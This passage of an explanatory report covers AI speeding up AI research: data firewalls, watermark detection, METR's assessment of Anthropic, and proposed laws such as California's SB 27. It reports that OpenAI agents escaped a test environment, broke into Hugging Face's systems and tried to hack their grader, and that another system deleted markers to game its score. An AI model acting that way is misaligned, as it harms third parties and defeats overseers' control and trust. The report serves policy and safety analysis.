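If the data accumulate, the i-th generation's error counts for only 1/i², and the total is proportional to

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … < 1.65

however many generations follow. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) cautions that accumulation prevents collapse only under certain mathematical conditions, and in Gerstgrasser and colleagues' own tests with images, errors still rose slowly. The children's stories that served as the "real" data were themselves the work of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The experiment therefore shows that developers can preserve the variety of whatever data they start with, whether or not people wrote them.

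Model collapse is a poor substitute for a firewall because a developer can avoid most of the damage by keeping its old data and checking new outputs before training on them. *SynthSentry* (2026) reports that the known remedies assume the developer controls the loop, knows which model produced the text, or has reliable labels for it. Often, none of these conditions holds for text crawled from the web.

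### Recognising AI text

AI-written text is common on the web. In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues at Pew (2026) ran a detector on English-language pages from a public web archive. Of 10,000 pages collected in July 2026, 10% showed significant signs of AI authorship. Among pages published since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the share was over a third. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) reports the company Graphite's higher estimate that AI has produced about half of new online articles since early 2025. Graphite counted only articles and lists, whereas the Pew researchers counted pages of every kind.

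In the Pew sample, the detector flagged about 1% of .com pages from 2021 and 2022, before ChatGPT existed. Few pages from those years could have been AI-written, so the detector probably flags about one human-written page in 100 by mistake. A developer could tolerate losing that many. But the old pages can't show how much AI text the detector misses. It relies on patterns of wording and sentence structure. A person or another model could remove some of those patterns by paraphrasing, and a list of numbers has no sentence structure.

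Watermarks are a more deliberate way to mark AI text. *Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking* (2025) outlines a common method, in which a secret key divides the vocabulary into a green list and a red list, and software makes the model favour green tokens. Anyone with the key can then count the green tokens in a text. For example, if half the vocabulary is green, an ordinary text of 200 tokens should contain about 100 green ones, with a standard deviation of about 7. A watermarked text might contain 140, almost six standard deviations above the average. If a paraphrase effectively randomised half the tokens, the expected count would fall to 120, which is less than three standard deviations above the average and much weaker evidence of a watermark.

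A student model trained on watermarked text picks up a slight preference for the tokens the watermark favours, known as the green list. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024) calls this effect radioactivity. To test for it, an investigator runs watermarked text through the student and checks how strongly its predictions favour the green list. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) reports that this test worked when only 5% of the fine-tuning text was watermarked, with a probability below 1 in 100,000 that chance alone would produce so strong a result. The 2024 paper found that training on a model's outputs is difficult to detect in the most realistic cases if those outputs carry no watermark.

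These tests happen after training, so they can expose a breach but not prevent one. They also work only if the developer watermarked the teacher's outputs. They concern fine-tuning, where the suspect text can be a large share of the data. In pre-training on trillions of tokens, the same amount of text would be a far smaller share and harder to detect.

### Filters, provenance and cutoff dates

Filtering by content is the least burdensome option. A developer can run a detector over its data automatically, which would remove much of the ordinary AI text that a crawler picks up and perhaps 1% of the human pages. It would not have removed the number sequences or the general answers used in the subliminal learning experiments. Those had already passed filters written specifically to catch the trait.

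A developer might try scrambling the data instead. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) cites earlier experiments in which shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the text destroyed the signal. Hadley and Gultepe argue that the signal depends on accidental quirks in a model's weights, not on meaning, so even small changes to the data can disrupt it. But when Tang and colleagues replaced a teacher's sequences with random numbers drawn at the same frequencies, these still produced 40–92% of the original transfer in Pythia models and 5–36% in OLMo models. Scrambling also ruins most useful data, such as computer programs, which don't run once shuffled.

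Provenance tracking records where each piece of data came from when it is generated. The record identifies the model and the date, and stays with the text through every copy and edit, so nobody has to work out what the text might carry. Askin and colleagues found that safe distillation depends on the teacher as well as on the content of the data, which supports this approach. One company could do this for its own models because it controls all the computers that generate their outputs. Complete records would also have to cover scores, probabilities and decisions about which data to keep. Tracking fails when a customer pastes an answer into a web page without its record and a crawler later collects the page. A watermark might identify some of that text if nobody has rewritten it much.

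The main drawback of acting on these records is that a company must give up training data. *BeyondWeb* (2025) explains that the supply of high-quality web text cannot keep up with the amounts developers now want for training, and that synthetic data fill the gap. Researchers at Meta trained more than 1,000 models for *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025). With large amounts of data, models trained on one-third AI-rephrased web text and two-thirds ordinary web text learned to predict text as accurately as models trained on web text alone, and did so 5 to 10 times faster. A company that banned all synthetic data would lose that speedup.

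A narrower ban might burden developers much less. The Meta researchers found that rephrasing models with more than about 8 billion weights, which is small by current standards, did not necessarily produce better training data. Developers could therefore use an old, small model for rephrasing and exclude only the newest model's outputs. Provenance records would let them tell the two models' outputs apart, but a general detector of AI text would not.

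A cutoff date is simpler to check. If a developer uses only archived copies of the web from before a model existed, that model cannot have written any of them. The date of the archive matters more than the date on the page, because only 10–15% of pages carry a publication date in their code, according to Pew Research Center. A cutoff in November 2022 would exclude nearly all AI text, but also everything people have written since, including news, scientific papers and documentation for new software. For a firewall around one new model, the cutoff could be the day that model first ran. The developer would then lose only recent material and could keep using the outputs of older models. It would still have to keep the new model from sorting or scoring the archive.

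A complete version of any of these barriers would stop reinforcement learning. The attempts that a model trains on are AI outputs, and they don't exist until training begins, so no archive can supply them. Exempting reinforcement learning would preserve one of the main ways developers improve their models, but also much of the feedback that a firewall is supposed to block. A narrower exemption could require ordinary programs, such as proof checkers or software tests, to grade the attempts. If a newer model grades them instead, the procedure is close to on-policy distillation, which can pass on the teacher model's traits.

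## How much AI companies already use AI to build AI

Even if a company kept a model's outputs out of the next model's training data, those outputs could still influence the next model through code, experiments and research decisions. AI companies use AI in this way every working day. Most of the public evidence on how much it speeds up their work is about Anthropic, which has published figures about its own staff and let outside researchers inspect some of its internal data.

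### Who writes the code

In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase. The share had been in the low single digits before February 2025, when the company released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code.

The figure is a share of lines of code, excluding scripts and experimental code. Anthropic's leaders have publicly given a higher estimate of 90% or more, which includes them. The company considers the lower figure conservative because its records miss some of Claude's lines, and because the lines not attributed to Claude include code that ordinary programs generated.

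A count of lines doesn't show who decided what the code should do. A thousand lines of routine tests count a thousand times as much as a one-line change that rescues a training run. The figure also combines code for training models with code for everything else the company runs, such as its chatbot's website. A firewall would need to separate the two, because only some of this code helps build a successor.

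Earlier claims of this kind were less reliable. In March 2025 Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Seven months later, *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, by the AI safety group Redwood Research, disputed reports that his prediction had come true at Anthropic.

### From more code to faster research

Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa (2026), of the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, examined what the figure would imply if the code were as good as before and no more verbose. Under every standard economic model he tried, coding agents alone would have more than doubled a researcher's effective output. He presented this as his own opinion, and others at METR disagree with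 it.

Staff give higher estimates. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 people on its research teams, and the median answer was that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview, then its newest model, as they would have without any AI. The company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls such a large gain very unlikely. Taken literally, the claim means that Anthropic would be indifferent between keeping its AI tools and having technical staff who could do four hours of work in every hour, including meetings and thinking.

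People may also confuse speed with value. In a survey by METR (2026), respondents' median estimate was that AI made them 3 times as fast, but they estimated that it made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. For example, an engineer who can make a chart in a third of the time may make three charts where one would have been enough.

METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's use of a staff survey in its February risk report, partly because the sample was small and the questions were poorly worded. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a "no". METR's more important objection was that Anthropic had considered whether AI could fully automate research but overlooked how much AI could speed up research before then.

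Tests of particular research skills avoid some of these problems. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3 times in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a speedup of 4 times. Anthropic cautions against reading these figures as speedups of real training, because the starting code leaves a lot of room for improvement.

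Claude is worse at deciding what to try next. Anthropic collected 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's 64% of the time. In a separate set of 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. It therefore makes sense for a researcher who is stuck to ask Claude for advice, but letting Claude make every decision would probably make the research worse.

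### An outside team measures the pace

From August to October 2026, METR examined whether Anthropic was really making faster progress. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) points out that the team did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

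The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. METR found that Anthropic's scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR handled the data. It fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers, possibly because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' ability and so made the later rise look steeper than it was. Including unreleased models also matters. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, with only the public models, someone could still argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate.

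From all its evidence, METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. It would not have been surprised by a true speedup near 1.3x or 3x. METR's team disagreed somewhat.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current speedup, though other factors had probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. AI alone would then have added about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, raising the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate. METR understood that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without people, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

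Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and it redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold details that could speed up other developers. METR acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

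Secrecy helps anyone who wants to slow the feedback loop, because it keeps one laboratory's gains from spreading to its rivals. But it also lets a company shape what the public learns about its pace. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version, the company gave a central estimate just below 2 and considered a higher figure plausible, although it thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one indicator in that version. The public statement was consistent with these numbers, but "about 2" would have described them better.

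### Has Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

The factor of 2 matters because Anthropic wrote it into its Responsible Scaling Policy, the document that sets out its safety commitments. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises the July 2026 version, which defines a threshold of dramatic acceleration with two conditions:

1. Anthropic observes or expects progress in overall capabilities at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research.
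2. The increase is plausibly due to AI automating that research, and not to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

Anthropic wrote in the filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence, argues that the company has already crossed it. She relies on METR's findings that progress has roughly doubled and that AI is probably the main cause.

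Her case is stronger on the cause than on the speed. The policy requires only a plausible link to AI, and METR's guess of 80% easily meets that standard. But METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 includes values below 2, so the pace may not have doubled. METR also compared recent progress with the trend from March 2024 to October 2025, whereas the policy uses the fastest sustained earlier rate, which may have been higher. The company does not need proof of a doubling, though, because expecting one is enough. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

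Cotra then gives three reasons to think that if overall progress has doubled, AI must be helping researchers by much more than a factor of 2.

Researchers are responsible for only part of the progress. A model's capability depends on "effective compute", the computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods, so the growth rates of the two add together. If each contributes 1 unit of growth a year, the total is 2. Doubling that to 4 while compute still contributes 1 requires methods to contribute 3, which means improving three times as fast. If methods had contributed two thirds of the original growth, they would need to improve 2.5 times as fast. Allowing for uncertainty about AI's part, Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3.

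Finding better methods also takes computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter equally, in a standard economic formula called Cobb-Douglas:

rate of improvement ∝ √(research labour × experimental compute)

If experimental compute grows no faster than before, improving methods 2 to 3 times as fast takes 4 to 9 times as much labour.

Finally, faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the help from AI has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. Cotra's very uncertain estimate is about 10 times, which would be like giving each researcher ten working days for every day that passes. Anthropic staff informally report a gain of about 12 times.

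Small changes in the starting figure change this result a lot. METR's comparison across all developers has overall progress at 1.4 times its original speed. If methods had contributed half the original growth, they would need to improve 1.8 times as fast, which would take about 3.2 times the labour before allowing for ideas becoming harder to find. The self-reports of 12 times offer limited support, given how much people in earlier surveys seem to have overestimated their gains.

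### Experiments and judgement still take time

Cotra's formula also assumes that extra labour can always make up for scarce computing power. But if half the time in every research project goes to waiting for experiments to finish, even an AI that did all the other work instantly could only double the pace. This is an example of Amdahl's law, under which the parts of a process that have not sped up limit the whole. Researchers can partly get around the limit by choosing smaller or better experiments, so the real speedup probably lies between what the two models predict.

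Anthropic has already met one such limit, because people cannot review code as fast as Claude writes it. The company responded partly by having Claude review every proposed change too. The Associated Press article *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR found no shortage of computing power or data holding back the company's progress. The details of that finding are redacted.

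Benchmarks may exaggerate how much of a researcher's job AI can do. The research group Epoch AI tested models on tasks its own staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, which require gathering context and using tools. It held the models to the standards it expects of people. The leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, *We tried to automate Epoch*, October 2026).

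A later article, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026), found that none of six models met Epoch's standard for an employee on any task. The models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and struggled to identify the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. Two Claude models reached a contractor's standard at analysing a data centre.

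GPT-6.2 Astra scored 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2 on these tasks, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's capabilities index. METR's main measurement uses a version of that index, so a doubling on the index need not mean that models are becoming useful researchers twice as fast. But Epoch's staff study AI and do not train frontier models. A model that writes poor research plans may still be excellent at speeding up training code, and METR was measuring progress at a company where people supply the plans.

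The artist and researcher Eryk Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, questions the word "self". He argues that recent gains come largely from reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as coding and mathematics. This progress does not show that a model can choose its own direction. Many copies of one model may also converge on the same ideas, and a loop without new information could amplify its own noise, like a microphone next to its speaker.

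As evidence, he cites an experiment that gave AI agents research questions from unpublished papers submitted to the NeurIPS 2026 conference. The agents had to design and run their own studies, and the papers' human authors graded them. The agents handled the engineering but failed at the research, often continuing with approaches that had clearly failed.

Salvaggio's criticism is a good reason to doubt that today's systems could improve indefinitely without people. It applies less to the human-assisted loop, because a researcher can notice that an approach has failed and start the agent on another.

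### A test environment that did not hold

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped the controlled environment of a security test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company whose platform hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's account, as Reuters reported in FBC News' *OpenAI AI agent escapes test, hacks Hugging Face platform* (2026), the agents reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face to try to satisfy the goal of the test.

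Hugging Face dated the attack to 9–13 July and recovered a record of about 17,600 actions. Fortune (2026) reports that most of them failed but that together they gradually opened a way in. On 16 July the company disclosed that it had caught and contained an attack by an autonomous agent. It did not yet know whose agent it was and had reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Five days later, OpenAI identified its models as the source. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent.

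The agents reached systems that Hugging Face uses to run its service. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026) lists internal credentials, a database, computing clusters, some code repositories and five customer datasets that appeared to be related to benchmarks. OpenAI said its GPT-5.6 Sol model and an internal prototype were involved. Hugging Face found that no unauthorised software change had reached users, though this does not prove that the agents could not have made one.

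Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, adds that the agents tried to hack the grader scoring their performance. He considers the incident a warning to the whole industry and acknowledges that similar but less severe incidents have happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic. The agents' aim resembles that of the much weaker system that removed markers from its own records to get a perfect score, but their attempt affected another company.

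Software agents can keep trying after thousands of failures. A barrier that stopped 99.9% of attempts would still let through about 18 out of 17,600. A company that relies on isolation therefore also needs to detect repeated failures and shut the agent down before an attempt succeeds.

Isolation would be even less useful against the feedback loop inside a company, because research agents work on the company's own systems with its permission, whereas OpenAI's agents had to break out of a test environment. Cutting off research agents' access would also stop repairs like one at Anthropic, where a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computing cluster, and it found the cause in about two hours.

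### What a firewall would interrupt

One Anthropic employee reported in 2026 not having personally written any code for about five months. A complete ban on using AI for capabilities research would now require the company to reorganise, because engineers would have to go back to writing code by hand in a codebase that has grown much faster than people could have read it.

METR's figures allow a rough estimate of how much progress would slow without AI. If AI supplies 80% of the speedup from 1 to 1.9, removing it would reduce progress to about 1.2 times the old rate, a loss of more than a third. The loss could be larger at first while staff readjusted, and Cotra's point about ideas getting harder suggests that the pace might even fall below the old rate. A wait that applies only to the newest model, such as Anthropic's 14-day experiment, slows progress far less because staff can keep using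 earlier models.

A ban would also have to address the code that AI has already written. If Anthropic kept it, code written by earlier models would still be used to build each new one. Removing it would mean replacing most of the company's recent code, and Anthropic's records of which lines Claude wrote are incomplete.

Exempting safety research would preserve some valuable work. In one project, Claude agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. On the project's measure, the agents closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's best, compared with 23% for two researchers working for about a week. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models. The same agents, tools and computing clusters can also be used for capabilities research, so an inspector would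 need to know how the company divides its resources between safety and capabilities. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divides its computing power, but the company dropped that part of the assessment midway through.

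## Which computations and uses the proposed rules would forbid

Early firewall proposals offered a broad principle. The rules that companies and legislators proposed in 2026 specify uses, amounts of computing power and numbers of days, but their definitions still don't clearly cover several common kinds of work.

### From a red line to a research ban

In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Beijing agreed on a set of red lines, including that no AI system should be able to "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". The rule also covers creating new AI systems of similar or greater ability, so an AI could not evade it by writing a successor. But an engineer who asks a model to speed up a training run, reads the code and installs it has supplied both approval and assistance. The Beijing wording would therefore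 allow the human-assisted self-improvement that AI companies rely on today.

*A Narrow Path*, a plan that the campaign group ControlAI published later that year, would prohibit AIs that improve other AIs "at machine speed". Under this wording, a person's approval would not be enough if it had become a formality. Deciding how to measure the speed is harder, because a model may write a training script in two minutes that engineers then spend a week testing.

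In 2025 researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted a treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, that would apply whether people or AI made the improvements. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP (arithmetic operations) and monitor those above 10²². It would also prohibit research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify, such as work on more efficient training methods, even if that research was done with pencil and paper. The research ban is necessary because better methods weaken a limit on computing power. If training became ten times as efficient, a legal run of 10²⁴ FLOP could produce a model that would previously have taken an illegal 10²⁵.

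### Waiting before a new model does research

The waiting period that Amodei proposed in November 2026 would allow much more. It bars only the use of a significantly better model for capabilities research, and only for the first 60 to 90 days. If a company finished a stronger model every three months and waited 90 days each time, its researchers would always be one model behind.

The wait is meant to give companies and regulators time to finish safety tests and risk assessments. Amodei proposes it as one of five principles for legislation. The others include requirements for risk assessments, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators, who are outsiders with access similar to an employee's. The auditors and evaluators could check whether a company had observed the wait.

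Amodei's essay is an outline, not a bill. In a post on 7 December, reprinted in Chinese in 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026), he promised that Anthropic would support waiting periods in state and federal law. He also admitted that the company's earlier, leaked legislative text would have overridden too much state law. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), quotes Amodei's current view that a federal bill should "primarily be a floor rather than a ceiling".

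Anthropic's own experiment covers each new frontier model, which is simpler because nobody has to decide whether the model is significantly better than the last. But its 14-day wait is less than a quarter of the shortest wait Amodei wants the law to require. Anthropic also decides what counts as capabilities research and can end the experiment at any time.

The experiment's 14-day wait limits what staff may do with a model once they have it. It is separate from the six-week delay in training Anthropic's next model, which Constantin describes in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (2026).

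When a wait is short, its starting point matters as much as its length. If the 14-day wait began at the end of pre-training, post-training could take up the whole period, and researchers would have the finished model the day it was ready. If the wait began after the last round of training, the company would lose two weeks of use.

### California's SB 27

State Senator Josh Becker introduced the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, or SB 27, on 7 December 2026. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sponsors it with two advocacy groups, Encode and the Secure AI Project. In *Analyzing SB 27*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed account of the limits the bill would set. They support the bill and advised the Secure AI Project on it, but also criticise it at length.

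The bill's version of the waiting period, a deployment lag, would take effect on 1 April 2027. The lag would start from the last change to a frontier model's weights. Until it ended, a very large developer could only train the model, evaluate it, serve it to customers, or run it for safety and security. The developer could not use the model internally to automate frontier AI research and development, or use the model's outputs to materially improve frontier AI architectures or training processes.

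The restriction on outputs brings SB 27 close to a full firewall. If a researcher learned a better training method from a customer's conversation with the model and the developer then used that method, SB 27 would apparently cover it, while a rule about who may run the model would not.

Measuring the lag from the last change to the weights gives a clear start date, but it also delays the use of repaired models. Suppose the lag is 90 days and a developer finishes a model on 1 April. Researchers can use it from 30 June. If the developer retrains it on 1 June to fix a security flaw, researchers have to wait until 30 August for the repaired version but can still use the flawed one from 30 June. The developer would then have a reason to keep an unrepaired copy for research.

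The rules also do not make clear how to treat ordinary office work. Drafting a lease is neither frontier AI research nor one of the four permitted uses. If "only" is read strictly, the company's lawyers would also have to wait, which the sponsors presumably do not intend. Lifland and colleagues consider the definition of the lag good but "somewhat vague", and suggest it might need more detail to be enforceable.

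From the same date, SB 27 would also bar very large developers from using more than a fixed percentage of their computing power for frontier AI research and development, including training, experiments and running AI agents. This would restrict research by people as well as by AI, since both need experiments. But a percentage cap does not limit the total computing power used for research. Under a 40% cap, a developer with 100 units of computing power could use 40 for research. If it doubled its computing power and found enough customers for the rest, it could use 80. Mowshowitz, in *RTFB* (2026), reports that an OpenAI employee who posts as Roon had mixed feelings about SB 27 because of these fractional caps.

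Two thresholds determine who has to comply. A frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. If each chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, 10,000 chips reach that total in about a month. A very large frontier developer is one that has trained such a model and spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research and development, including staff pay, in the past 12 months. According to The San Francisco Focal's *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026), Becker expects the bill to cover the five fastest-moving laboratories, but he did not name them.

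The bill still leaves blank its most important numbers, the length of the lag and the percentage for the compute cap. The law would be very different with a lag of 14 days than with one of nine months, or with a cap of 20% than with one of 80%.

The maximum fine is also incomplete. For each day of each violation, it is $1 million or an unspecified percentage of the developer's global annual revenue, whichever is greater. For a company with revenue of $50 billion, 1% would be $500 million a day. If the percentage were tiny, the maximum would be $1 million a day, or $90 million for violating a 90-day lag for all 90 days. A company might pay that to get ahead. Only the attorney general could bring a case. The attorney general could also ask a court to order the company to stop, but there are no criminal penalties.

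From July 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services could slow AI progress in other ways or require developers to devote a minimum share of their computing power to safety. Two San Francisco Focal reports differ on how much would happen automatically. One describes a cap and a lag that the office would review every quarter. The other, *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills* (2026), describes powers that the office could use only after certain findings. According to Lifland and colleagues, the cap and lag would begin in April and the office would get its additional powers in July.

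Each developer would also have to publish monthly reports covering its models' abilities, how the company divides its computing power, and staff surveys on how much AI helps their work. Independent verification would not start until 1 October 2028, 18 months after the limits take effect. Until then, the regulator would have no auditing power of its own, so the state would depend largely on what the companies chose to disclose.

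### How a smaller model could escape the rule

The lag and the cap apply only to models above 10²⁵ FLOP, so a company could do its AI research with smaller models. Lifland and colleagues consider this one of the bill's two main weaknesses. The lag is meant to limit researchers to an older, weaker model. But if training methods improve fast enough, a newly trained small model will be better than the old large one, and the company can use it immediately.

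How soon this happens depends on how much compute the older model was trained with. If it took 10²⁶ FLOP, a new model just under the threshold has a tenth of that, so training would have to become ten times as efficient for the new model to match it. That takes about two years if efficiency triples every year. If the older model took only 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, efficiency needs only to double, which takes less than eight months at the same rate. Lifland and colleagues think that progress is "probably already fast enough" to defeat a lag of several months, but outsiders can't easily check this because the training methods are secret.

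Distillation could make the escape quicker. A company might train a new large model, have it write training data for a small one, and use the small one for research the next day. SB 27 restricts outputs that improve *frontier* architectures and training processes. Since the small model is below the frontier threshold, the company could argue that the restriction doesn't cover training it. A regulator could reply that the small model is just a way to get the large model's help with frontier research. A clause applying the large model's lag to any model distilled from it would settle the dispute.

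Companies might also use small models to avoid the compute cap, or cut their spending on large models until they no longer met the $1 billion test. Lifland and colleagues recommend removing or revising the exemption. Removing it would extend the lag to even tiny models, such as one that sorts error messages. It might be better to lower the threshold as methods improve, or to compare a small model's test scores with those of the older models that researchers are allowed to use.

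### Bans, monitoring and company thresholds

California legislators introduced several other bills on the same day as SB 27. One of them, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 1, would require developers to assess severe threats, including recursive self-improvement, before using a model internally or releasing it. In an emergency, the state could also order a developer to suspend a model's training, use or release, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). The state would therefore have to judge the danger of particular models under AB 1, whereas SB 27's lag would apply to every frontier model, however safe it seemed.

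The proposal closest to a flat ban is State Senator Jerry McNerney's temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, described in KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026). This is apparently SB 11, which Mowshowitz calls "an outright moratorium". Its effect will depend on how it defines self-improvement. The moratorium would not affect current practice if the term means an AI that builds its successor without people, but almost every AI company would be breaking the law if it includes any AI assistance.

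Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed that Congress prohibit a kind of system rather than a kind of work. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines artificial superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that could easily be modified to do so. The definition also includes AI able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Matching human performance is a much lower bar than the usual meaning of superintelligence. Some current models can prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades but are worse than an ordinary employee at planning research, so lawyers could argue about whether the law already covers them.

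The same bill would pause "advanced AI development" until a new federal agency had set rules and begun reviewing models. People who broke the ban or the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty". The summary does not mention AI research by AI. Such research would stop during the pause if it counted as advanced development, and the agency's rules would determine whether it could resume.

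The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would forbid nothing. According to *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, from the office of Rep. George Whitesides, it would direct the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation to track how well AI can do AI research. Evaluators would have to test directly whether a frontier model can carry out AI research by itself. They could also request internal figures from companies that have testing agreements with the government, including estimates of how much work was not reviewed by staff. A regulator would need figures like these to fill in SB 27's blanks sensibly.

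OpenAI sets its own thresholds for AI self-improvement in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework. At the "High" level, a model helps every researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would, and OpenAI requires stronger security. At the "Critical" level, a model either works as a superhuman research scientist or speeds up development for several months, so that a generation's worth of progress takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024. OpenAI would then halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards.

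Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, which it revised twice in 2025, sets one level for models that substantially accelerate AI progress and another for models that could fully automate, at similar cost, the work of any Google team that improves AI. These levels call for tighter security and, for large-scale use inside the company, a review of the safety case. Like Anthropic's threshold of dramatic acceleration, they require safeguards once a model has reached a certain ability, but don't forbid researchers to use a new model below that level. A company that measures its own progress may also not discover that it has crossed a threshold until after months of faster research.

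| Text | What it restricts | Threshold | Exemptions | Duration | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty (2025) | Large training runs; research towards superintelligence | 10²⁴ FLOP for training; none for research | Current, safe applications | No fixed end | International body |
| Amodei's proposal | Using a new model to make future frontier models more capable | "Significantly greater capabilities" | Customers' use; older models | 60–90 days, extendable | Auditors and embedded evaluators |
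| Anthropic's experiment | Using a new model for capabilities research | Each new frontier model | Other uses; older models | 14 days | Anthropic |
| SB 27, deployment lag | Automating frontier research; using outputs to improve frontier training | 10²⁵ FLOP; developer spending over $1 billion a year | Training, evaluation, customers, safety and security | Blank | Independent verifiers of company reports, from October 2028 |
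| SB 27, compute cap | Share of computing power for frontier research | Same as the lag; share blank | Models under 10²⁵ FLOP | From April 2027 | Same as the lag |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Superintelligence; advanced AI development | Human-level performance across many tasks | None in the sponsors' summary | Permanent ban; pause until rules exist | New federal agency |
| Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act | Nothing | None | None needed | Continuing | Center for AI Standards and Innovation |
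| OpenAI's framework | Further development | Critical self-improvement | Work below that level | Until safeguards exist | OpenAI |
| Google DeepMind's framework | Large-scale use without a safety review | Substantial acceleration or full automation of AI research | Work below that level | Until the review is complete | Google DeepMind |

### Case 1: faster chip code

Suppose an engineer asks a company's newly finished model to speed up the code that multiplies matrices on the company's chips. The new code will shorten the next training run, much as AlphaEvolve's did for Gemini.

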